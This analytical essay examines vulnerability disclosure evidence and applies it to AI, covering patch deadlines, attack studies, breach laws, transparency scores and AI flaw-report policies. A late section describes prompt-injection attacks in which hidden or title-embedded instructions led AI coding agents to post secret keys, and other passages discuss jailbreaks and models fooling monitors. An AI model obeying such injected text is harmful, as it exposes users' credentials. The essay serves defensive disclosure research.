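The result depends on what the researchers adjust for. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, re-plotted the data as a survival curve, showing the share of flaws still unpatched after a given number of days. The curve was evidence against the popular belief that publication speeds up patches. But a raw curve can mislead, because if people tend to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those first, privately reported flaws will seem to get patched faster even if publication does put pressure on vendors. Bias may also run in the other direction, because finders and vendors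 often agree to publish when a patch is nearly ready, which makes publication look like the cause of a patch that was coming anyway.

Google's Project Zero has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014. To pressure vendors to fix a flaw, it reports the flaw to them privately and publishes it after 90 days even if there is no patch. Vendors fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws it reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

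These figures show that 90 days is usually enough, but Project Zero had no comparison group, so it's unclear what vendors would have done without a deadline. Vendors were getting better at releasing updates anyway, and they probably take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger.

Project Zero has since set separate times for announcing a flaw, patching it and publishing its details. In 2021 it began to wait 30 days after a timely patch before publishing details, so that users had time to install the patch. In July 2025 it started a trial in which it publicly names the affected vendor and product, along with the deadline, within about a week of reporting a flaw. It gives no technical details at that stage. Companies that build on the vendor's code then know that a fix is coming, while attackers learn very little.

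### Does publication bring more attacks?

Swire's model left open whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, because that depends on how each side reacts.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied this question with honeypots, which are unused computers that researchers connect to the internet to see who attacks them. They had recordings from 14 honeypots over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and searched the recordings for the pattern of data that marks an attempt to exploit each one. Because the honeypots recorded all their traffic, the researchers could also find attacks made on a flaw before anyone had published it.

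Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws. The researchers compared how attacks changed from one period to the next for secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and patched flaws. They concluded that publication added 0.74 attacks per host per day and that patching a published flaw removed 0.48.

Both estimates come from a table with a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published but unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 per host per day. The table enters this as a rise of 1.96, and it contains a few smaller slips too. Recomputing the effects from the table's own averages gives quite different results:

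| Change | Attacks per host per day, as printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw | +0.74 | +0.27 |
| Patching a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.02 |
| Patching and publishing a secret flaw together | +0.25 | +0.29 |

Publication still appears to increase attacks, but only about a third as much, and the benefit of patching a known flaw disappears. Even the 0.27 depends on the first period, when secret flaws drew an average of 2.38 attacks a day, with a standard error of 2.22. Without that period, the effect is slightly negative.

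The paper's better evidence is a regression that compares each flaw with itself over time. In that analysis, a flaw drew about 0.11 more attacks per host per day after publication, and another 0.17 after a patch came out. When Arora and colleagues also controlled for the age of the flaw and the patch, the estimated effect of a patch changed sign, to about 31 fewer attacks per host per day. That estimate is hard to believe, since flaws in every category drew fewer than one attack a day on average.

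The honeypots therefore provide fairly weak evidence that publication increases attacks, and no reliable estimate of the effect of patches. They also record only attempts, so attacks could rise while damage falls if users have protected themselves. And because they attract people who attack indiscriminately, they reveal little about attackers who target a particular company.

One simpler finding seems informative: the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but only 16 days after a flaw became public with one. The researchers attribute this to attackers comparing the software before and after the patch to see what the vendor changed. A vendor of packaged software therefore can't repair a flaw without disclosing a good deal about it.

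### Full disclosure moves attacks forward

Honeypots are decoys, so they can't show what happens to real businesses. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) used 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, raised by intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of SecureWorks, a security company. These systems raise an alert when network traffic matches the signature of a known attack.

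One study compared flaws that became public in the ordinary way with flaws sold to one of two programmes, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative. These programmes paid the finder and told the vendor and their own subscribers about the flaw before the public. Details could leak from this limited disclosure, because the protection subscribers received contained clues about the flaw.

Limited disclosure made no significant difference to whether attackers ever exploited a flaw. In the first week after publication, however, attackers began exploiting the sold flaws at about a quarter of the rate of the others. This result is shaky because attackers exploited only 39 flaws that quickly, and it is significant only at the 10% level. The sold flaws also generated about 28% fewer alerts, which is a firmer result.

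The two groups of flaws differed from the start, though. Ransbotham and colleagues point out that many flaws in the ordinary group were discovered because attackers were already using them. That alone would make the ordinary group look more heavily attacked. The researchers adjusted for each flaw's complexity and potential damage, but had no measure of whether attackers knew about it beforehand.

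Their finding about signatures has a similar problem. Attackers exploited a flaw about 2.4 times as quickly if a signature existed when the flaw became public. They may have learned from the signature, as the researchers suggest, but security companies may also write signatures first for the flaws they expect attackers to use.

Mitra and Ransbotham later used the same kind of alert data to compare full disclosure with coordinated disclosure. On LSE's business blog, they report that attacks both started and ended sooner after full disclosure, so the total was about the same. They infer that defenders also reacted faster, because attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis, had found a slightly lower total after full disclosure.

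An equal number of attacks doesn't mean equal harm. In the model that Arora and colleagues built for their honeypot data, the expected number of successful attacks is

k × n × (1 − θ),

where k is the number of attempts, n is the share of systems with the flaw, and θ is the share of those that have installed the patch. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and half of all systems have the flaw. If 10% of the affected systems have the patch, 450 attempts succeed. If 50% have it, 250 succeed. Full disclosure brings k forward, but it apparently brings θ forward as well, and the alerts measure only k.

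The harm may also fall on different people. A bank with a security team can act on a public warning the same day, while a small charity may not read it for a month. Mitra and Ransbotham argue more generally that disclosure may do more harm to weaker and less sophisticated groups. Coordinated disclosure gives such groups a patch before the attacks start, but the patch helps only if they install it.

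### Telling the people whose data leaked

Telling victims about a data breach differs from publishing a software flaw, because the attackers already have the data. From 2002 to 2009, 45 US states adopted laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen or might have been. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

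Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that data breach disclosure laws had no statistically significant effect on identity theft, a result iTnews reported at the time in *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* Later, with data up to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7% on average. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and allowed for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes over time.

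The size of the effect depends on what the 5.7% is a percentage of. Romanosky and colleagues describe it in one place as a fall in identity thefts that breaches caused and in another simply as a fall in identity theft. They also cite an estimate that company breaches caused up to 30% of identity thefts with a known cause. If all identity theft fell by 5.7% and breaches caused 30% of it, the laws prevented 19% of the thefts they could have affected.

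The main weakness is that the data come from victims' own reports. A person who has received a warning letter may be more likely to notice and report a theft, which would hide part of the laws' benefit. National companies may also have sent letters to customers in states that didn't require them, making the states with and without laws look more alike. The true effect could therefore be larger than the measured one. But a state may pass such a law as part of a wider effort against fraud, and the other measures could account for some of the fall.

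The laws also varied. An abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* criticises legal scholars for treating the laws as if they only informed consumers. Some also require companies to inform regulators or credit agencies, and the laws differ in who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before a company has to send a notice. Their average effect could therefore combine some laws that worked well with others that did almost nothing.

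Romanosky and colleagues avoided using the number of reported breaches as a measure. That number rose after the laws took effect because companies had to report breaches they would previously have kept quiet. Reported AI incidents will rise for the same reason under any new reporting law, so an increase won't by itself mean that the systems have become more dangerous.

Notification could reduce theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can close accounts or freeze their credit, and companies may invest in security to avoid having to send notices. The second works only if disclosure hurts the company. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for the most obvious harm, lost sales, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest home improvement retailer in the United States. Home Depot took several months to disclose the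 theft, apparently because it didn't know about it until a journalist, Brian Krebs, reported it in September 2014.

The study compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with 114 stores that were farther away. Angry customers could easily switch only at the first group. The study found no difference between the two groups' debit-card sales over 20 weeks.

Their title overstates what the data show. The estimated effect on sales was zero, but the standard error was about 9%, so the data can't rule out a fall of 16%. The estimate for visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design would also miss customers who bought less from every Home Depot, whether or not there was a Lowe's nearby. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer whose customers did spend less through the breached channel, though the effect faded.

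Still, a company that loses tens of millions of card numbers and sees no obvious drop in business has less to fear from disclosure than supporters of disclosure laws assumed. Home Depot did warn investors about lawsuits, liabilities and repair costs, which may put more effective pressure on companies. Publicity also isn't always necessary, as Hydari and colleagues describe a study by Zhuang and others in which companies improved their security after learning they were vulnerable.

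### A radio cipher and a stockpiled flaw

Statistical studies mostly cover secrecy that lasts for weeks or months. Two well-known cases lasted for years.

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, ambulance services, armies and railways use in more than 100 countries. The European standards body ETSI published the standard in 1995 but kept its encryption algorithms secret, and manufacturers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see them. A small Dutch security firm, Midnight Blue, recovered the algorithms from a radio. It warned the Dutch authorities in late 2021 and published its findings in July 2023, which gave governments and manufacturers about a year and a half to prepare.

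Midnight Blue had found five vulnerabilities. The worst was in TEA1, a cipher with an 80-bit key but only 32 bits of effective strength. This cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, so an ordinary computer could break the cipher in minutes. ETSI replied that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. Some people involved in the design therefore knew it was weak, but many organisations that relied on it did not.

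Secrecy presumably kept casual eavesdroppers away. But it also kept away the independent cryptographers who would have raised the alarm in the 1990s, and it did not protect against an intelligence agency that could take a radio apart. Nobody knows how many conversations outsiders listened to, because eavesdropping on radio leaves no trace. Later in 2023, ETSI decided to make the algorithms public.

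The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a serious flaw in Windows and, according to former officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*, used it for more than five years to gather intelligence without telling Microsoft. It warned the company only after learning that someone might have stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April, and on 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. In June, the NotPetya attack also used the tool and caused damage that the US government estimated at around $10 billion.

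The NSA's five years of silence were only partly to blame for WannaCry's damage. The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and the victims hadn't installed it. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, attackers could have studied the patch and attacked users who were slow to install it. But they would have had to build a tool themselves instead of getting a finished one from the NSA, and by 2017 far fewer computers would still have lacked the fix.

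In both cases the secret's owner had a good reason to keep it and little reason to reconsider over the years. The NSA gained intelligence continuously, while the harm fell on hospitals and shipping companies all at once. Reviewing each secret internally at fixed intervals might have helped. Warning Microsoft before the theft would have helped more, because it could then have started on a patch before the thieves knew about the flaw.

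### How AI has changed the timing

Attackers were getting faster well before AI could help them much. Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, reported that the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI can account for little of that fall, since models of the time were poor at writing exploits on their own.

More recently, AI has made the first step, writing a working exploit, very cheap. In August 2025 two researchers, Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet, described a system of AI agents that could produce working exploits for published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes, at about a dollar each. An exploit that works in a test isn't yet an attack on a real company, but writing one no longer takes a skilled person several days. Models have improved a great deal since then.

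Attackers are also exploiting a growing share of flaws by the day they are published. VulnCheck, which keeps a list of exploited flaws, found evidence that 32% of those it added in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day of publication, up from 24% in 2024. Publishing these flaws can only warn victims and perhaps inform additional attackers, because the first attackers already know about them. None of these figures separates attackers who use AI from those who don't, so they measure the speed of attacks overall, not AI's contribution to it.

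AI has also increased the number of reports that defenders have to read. The main public catalogue of software flaws grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. Many other reports are wrong and never enter the catalogue. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used in billions of devices, stopped paying for reports in January 2026, after a large number of plausible AI-written reports had reduced the share describing genuine flaws to below 5%.

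Good reports can overload maintainers too. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. In April, Mozilla fixed 271 that it had found with an early version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Mozilla has paid staff who can handle that many vulnerabilities, but a volunteer who maintains a small library on weekends faces the same 90-day disclosure deadline without that help.

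Whether this favours shorter or longer secrecy depends on the vendor's ability to meet a shorter deadline. In an invented example, an attacker has a 1% chance per month of independently finding a flaw that a researcher has reported. The chance is about 3% over 90 days and 1% over 30 days, so a faster patch makes little difference. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, the figures become 27% and 10%, and patching in 30 days instead of 90 prevents much more harm.

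But if the vendor needs 90 days whatever the deadline is, publishing after 30 days exposes every user to every attacker for two months to avoid a 27% chance that some attacker finds the flaw first. That would usually do more harm than good. A shorter deadline makes sense mainly for vendors who can use AI to write and test patches as quickly as others use it to find flaws.

Secrecy about a vulnerability loses most of its value once the patch is released. Withholding the technical details for another 30 days helped when attackers needed weeks to work them out from the patch. If an AI agent needs only minutes, the delay mostly keeps defenders uninformed. After release, automatic updates help more than secrecy because they get the patch to users sooner.

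On balance, AI is a reason to keep flaws secret for less time, with exceptions for maintainers who can't keep up. The case for telling affected parties early that a flaw exists, as in Project Zero's trial, is stronger than the case for publishing every detail sooner.

### What carries over to AI models

The studies of vendors assume that a flaw can be fixed, but many flaws in AI models have no clean fix. Blocking one phrasing that defeats a model's safety training leaves many variants that still work, and a stricter filter will also block legitimate requests. Retraining takes longer and can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Publication may put as much pressure on AI developers as it did on software vendors, but it is unlikely to produce a fix rate close to Project Zero's 93%.

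TEA1 may be a better precedent. Its users couldn't repair the cipher with a small patch and had to move to a stronger one or add another layer of encryption. Learning of the weakness still helped them, because they could stop sending sensitive messages over a channel they had wrongly trusted. Similarly, a company that learns its AI agent can be tricked by text on a web page can stop giving that agent access to its payroll, even if the developer has no fix.

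When the developer of a hosted model has a fix, it can repair the model centrally, so θ in the formula for successful attacks jumps from 0 to 1 and no user remains exposed by updating late. Attackers also have no patch to analyze, although they can still notice that a trick has stopped working. The finding that attacks come sooner when a patch accompanies publication therefore probably doesn't apply to hosted models. Once the developer has confirmed a fix, publishing the flaw should pose very little risk to its own users.

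The harm could be greater for users of other models with the same weakness, which is a reason to warn those models' developers first. When a software vendor issues a patch, it unavoidably reveals that something was wrong, and other vendors can examine the patch and check their own code. A developer can easily fix a hosted model without telling anyone. This protects its own customers, but its competitors may not discover that they have the same flaw until someone exploits it.

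Models with downloadable weights are more like the Windows computers of 2017, because many people will keep running the old version after the developer fixes a flaw. Keeping the flaw secret gives these users some protection at first, but less as time passes, and they won't receive an update automatically. They need to hear about the flaw fairly soon, along with advice on what to switch off.

These measurements are harder to repeat for AI. Ransbotham and colleagues could count attacks because a security company shared its alerts, and Arora, Nandkumar and Telang could because the Honeynet project gave them recordings from its honeypots. Attempts to misuse a hosted model appear mainly in the developer's logs, so an outsider can't calculate how much publication increased the use of a particular trick unless the developer shares at least the daily counts.

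Breach notification is the easiest practice to apply from software security to AI, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can repair the model. A company that an AI agent has broken into needs to know which systems the agent entered and when, but not how the agent works or why it misbehaved.

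## Audits of what AI companies publish and how they receive flaw reports

Outsiders can audit a developer by reading what it publishes and listing what is missing, even though they can't read its logs. A Stanford-led team has scored AI developers this way since 2023, and researchers in Edinburgh have studied AI companies' policies for accepting flaw reports.

### What the Transparency Index counts

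The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a set of 100 yes-or-no questions about a company and its flagship model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it and how the company deals with problems after release. A company earns a point for each question on which it discloses enough detail.

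The team asked 23 companies to submit a report, and seven did. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. For six more companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team searched public documents and wrote the reports itself. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct the results, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

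The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data (15% of the available points), how people use their models (25%) and computing power (26%). No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities, so readers can't tell whether a model did well because it had been trained on the questions.

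Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, and those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. This fits the economic argument that companies benefit from disclosure only when customers notice what is missing. Unlike most chatbot users, a bank choosing a model has lawyers who ask where the data came from. But the top scorers may also have less to hide. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million, far below the hundreds of millions for a leading model, so a rival would gain less by copying them.

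No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. The 2025 scores cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced, so the scores reflect practice in mid-2025.

### How much of the decline is real?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Most of the fall comes from changes to the Index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others harder. They also scored four companies for the first time, and these averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 averaged 49 in 2025, five or six points lower than the year before.

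*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, suggests that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them, which is another explanation that doesn't depend on secrecy.

Some companies did withdraw information, though. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Neither change matters much for security, but OpenAI also published less about how it handles misuse, which is more serious. It described the automated classifiers and human reviewers that looked for misuse of GPT-4, and the warnings and bans that followed. In the equivalent document for o3, it said little more than that the model could refuse to generate some images. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published neither a list like this nor a technical report for Llama 4, so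 people who build on Llama 4 have to find out by trial and error what Meta trained it to refuse.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The reports do help readers tell whether a company is withholding a fact or doesn't know it, which has long been a problem with blank answers. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence, which called the information proprietary, so the information presumably exists. Google was less clear about environmental impact. It cited the lack of a standard method of measurement, so it may have figures that it doesn't trust, or no figures.

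### Risks and capabilities

Wan and colleagues conclude that companies disclose less about their models' risks (32% of the available points) than about the models' capabilities (40%). These percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion, since the 13 companies earned a total of 21 points in each area. The percentages differ only because there were five questions about risks and four about capabilities.

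Comparing two matching questions gives more convincing evidence. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results when they released their models, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk test results. Companies have an obvious motive, since good capability results attract customers and bad risk results could help someone sue. However, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60% on risks and only 25% on capabilities, so the general finding doesn't apply to two of the most important developers.

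The total score is also a poor guide to openness about security. Seventeen of the questions concern risks, safeguards and monitoring after release, including theft of the model, bug bounties and the reporting of security incidents. Adding up the points for these 17 changes the ranking considerably:

| Company | All questions (of 100) | Risks, safeguards and monitoring (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 16 |
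| Writer | 72 | 10 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 11 |
| Google | 41 | 6 |
| Amazon | 39 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 4 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

(Wan and colleagues also give totals of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in places, but their published average works only with the totals shown here.)

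OpenAI ranks seventh overall but second on these 17 questions. OpenAI and Anthropic lost most of their points on training data and computing power, where each earned at most 3 out of 34. This roughly matches the pattern Bostrom's argument supports, in which a developer withholds what would help rivals build a stronger model and shares more about safety.

The results for downloadable models are more worrying. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the best-known developers of such models, together earned five of a possible 51 points. Their users most need to hear about flaws because they can't rely on the developer to fix every copy.

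Even the better companies mostly list their safeguards without saying how well they work. Eight published a list, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results on effectiveness. Eight companies also described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though both have cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Describing such protections in general terms apparently does little to weaken security, as Wan and colleagues argue.

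### Which flaws will companies accept reports about?

Someone who finds a flaw needs to know where to report it and whether the company wants the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how often AI companies publish this information. They took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm, and looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on bug-bounty platforms and through search engines.

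The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them separately coded the same 100 passages to check the method, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

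Developers of models did better than the average vendor. Only 8% of them had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science platforms.

Just seven vendors, or 3%, rejected AI reports outright. Piao and colleagues classify 103 vendors as "restrictive", but the other 96 are those with no channel for any kind of flaw. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed prompt-injection flaws even though its policy doesn't mention them. (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads.)

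Vendors that did mention AI were much happier to receive some kinds of flaw than others:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user isn't authorised to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past safety training) | 3 | 8 |
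| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

To explain their exclusions, eight vendors said certain flaws had no demonstrable effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such flaws were hard to reproduce. OpenAI excluded problems with model behaviour because nobody can fix them directly one at a time. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible.

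Google's point about the user's own session makes sense when the danger is that one customer will attack another. It makes less sense when a customer persuades a model to help write malicious code, because that also happens in the customer's own session but the victim is someone else.

The objection that a flaw can't be fixed is stronger, since paying a bounty for every successful phrasing could cost a great deal and change little. One solution is to pay only for methods that work across many requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) listed an Anthropic programme that paid up to $25,000 for such "universal" jailbreaks in high-risk areas. Google's programme covered several kinds of attack on models but not jailbreaks, and DeepSeek had no bounty for model flaws.

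Policies can also lag years behind research. Academics published the first attack for copying a model through its answers in 2016. Google and Microsoft didn't explicitly accept reports of such attacks until 2023, though they may have accepted some earlier under general rules. By contrast, Asana, a maker of work-management software, invited reports about prompt injection in 2020, before most people had heard of the problem.

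A reporting channel is useful only if somebody has time to read the reports. Both large companies and curl's maintainers are struggling with the volume of AI-assisted reports about ordinary software. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reported that Microsoft had paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before, and that Apple had limited how many bugs each researcher could report. If reports of AI flaws increase in the same way, a cap would be an easy way to save time, but it would turn away careful researchers as well as careless ones.

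### One report for every developer, and a promise not to sue

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and a large group of researchers, proposes that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules when testing. It also proposes that developers run programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them. Finally, it calls for a system that passes reports to every developer whose model may be affected.

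The form and the delivery system now exist in an early version called FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The existing forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive, and learned that many AI researchers didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

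FLARE-AI starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs people with such material to the proper authorities instead of accepting a report, because possessing it can be a crime. Other reporters have to complete only six fields and can add more detail. They then choose which developers, government agencies and databases should receive the report. By default the system keeps no copy, so attackers can't steal a central collection of unfixed flaws.

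Several recipients have agreed to connect their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster fixes. It helps only with flaws that outsiders find, not with those that a developer finds and fixes quietly.

Protection for researchers has moved more slowly. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but safety testers have to make such attempts. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do this in good faith. It needs to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a researcher without an account can't test a hosted model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who did it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that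 no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

Partial protection is more common. The figures from Piao and colleagues imply that roughly a fifth of the 264 vendors they studied had some kind of safe-harbour clause. But a clause in a bug-bounty policy may cover only research within the policy's scope, and most policies that mention jailbreaks put them out of scope.

Security researchers already have better protection in the United States. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law (CyberScoop). In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, including research into unsafe behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw (HackerOne, 2026). Its customers can use this alongside HackerOne's earlier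 safe harbour for software (MSSP Alert, *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*). The AI safe harbour protects researchers only if the company whose model they test has adopted it.

### Three fixes without a public notice

Companies sometimes pay for a report of a security flaw, act on it and never tell their users. The clearest documented case involves three tools that connect AI agents to GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes the case, relying mainly on Aonan Guan, the security researcher who found the flaws.

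Anthropic's tool checked proposed code changes for security problems. Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed change, and the tool followed them and posted secret access keys in a public comment. He used similar tricks against tools from Google and from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. For GitHub's tool, he hid the instructions in text that the tool could read but that didn't appear on the page.

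Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic rated it 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid him $100 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub first told him it knew about the problem and couldn't reproduce it, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three published a security advisory or requested an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws.

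Not disclosing a flaw can be reasonable when a developer fixes a hosted model for everyone at once. But these tools ran inside customers' own projects, and some customers had set them to stay on a particular version. Without a catalogue entry, the automatic scanners companies use to find outdated software wouldn't have flagged those versions.

An advisory could have told customers to remove the agent's access to valuable keys, even if, as the companies could argue, it couldn't have named a safe version because prompt injection has no complete fix. The catalogue can handle AI flaws, since it already lists others, including three in a different Anthropic tool.

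The Next Web doesn't report that anyone lost keys through these three flaws. The companies knew about a serious weakness and told customers very little, but the case doesn't show that their silence caused a break-in.

### Models that only employees can use

The audits provide even less information about internal deployment. Wan and colleagues scored models that the public could use or download, and bug bounties generally cover products that outsiders can reach. Outside researchers have no account with which to test a model that only employees can use. The company may publish a long document about the model when it is released, but by then employees may have been using it for months.

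Charnock and colleagues listed what developers should disclose about their internal use of AI models. They want developers to explain how internal models differ from public ones, report scores on a few tests of AI research ability, and state what share of internal computing goes to unreleased models. They also ask which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Finally, they ask what safeguards the developer has, whether it has tried to make a model fool the safeguards, which uses it prohibits, and how many employees have access.

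Developers have answered a few of these questions in passing. OpenAI said its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. Anthropic said employees used its Mythos model widely late in development, and that an early version made them four times as productive on average. Anthropic also published detailed test results and disclosed a large jump in the model's hacking ability before releasing Mythos.

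These statements reveal more about how useful the models are than about how well the companies supervise them. "Widely used" could mean that hundreds of engineers used the model for help with small pieces of code, or that it ran for days with access to the systems that train its successor. The statement about Codex at least specifies a task, but not what Codex could change without a person's approval.

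Some items on the list are more valuable for security than others. The share of changes that humans review and the results of attempts to fool the monitors would help a regulator judge whether a compromised model could plant a flaw unnoticed, but would do relatively little to help rivals build a better model. Test scores are less useful, partly because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, the best models may be close to the maximum on the tests they suggest. They propose giving the public only rounded summaries of figures on computing, because the full figures could spur rivals on. Information about how internal and public models are related could go to auditors immediately and to everyone else after a short delay.

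Some disclosures would embarrass the developer. If a company lets its models change important systems with hardly any human review, a regulator may object no matter how carefully the company words its report. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't remove this risk. They argue that developers benefit from finding such problems early. The company probably does, but it is less clear that the manager who approved the arrangement would.

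Outsiders are least able to examine the strongest models, partly because restricting access can protect the public, as when a model is unusually good at breaking into computers. But the restriction also shuts out most of the people who might find the model's flaws, while the developer's employees keep using it for work in which those flaws could matter most. Developers can reduce this conflict by giving selected outsiders access before release, though the public then has to rely on what those outsiders are allowed to report.

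### Do higher scores mean fewer incidents?

No published study seems to link a company's disclosure score to its number of security incidents. Piao and colleagues came closest by comparing vendors' policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Many policies therefore exclude kinds of failures that often reach the news. The researchers didn't test whether vendors with narrower policies had more incidents.

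Comparing companies by their public incident counts could easily give the wrong answer. Suppose an open company has 10 incidents and discloses eight, while a secretive one has 30 and discloses three. Anyone counting only public incidents would conclude that openness makes companies less safe. The number of users matters too. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of the company mentions in the incident data, but it has far more users than most of the other vendors.

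The Index covers too few companies to overcome these problems. With 13 companies, the correlation between scores and incidents would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, even if the incident counts were perfect. IBM and OpenAI also differ in so many other ways that it would be hard to attribute any difference in their safety records to transparency.

The scores can mislead because they measure what companies publish. Anthropic earned no point for its bug bounty because it hadn't published some of the key terms, while OpenAI earned one for describing its bounty in detail. But Piao and colleagues put Anthropic among the nine vendors that most actively encouraged reports of AI flaws, and OpenAI in a group that sent such reports to a separate channel without rewards. Their assessment would have been more useful to a researcher with a new jailbreak.

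Under Wan and colleagues' rules, a company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the requested information and naming who has it. Writer got full marks on usage data, although the researchers found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. The rule sensibly separates ignorance from secrecy, but it means that a high score doesn't guarantee much information.

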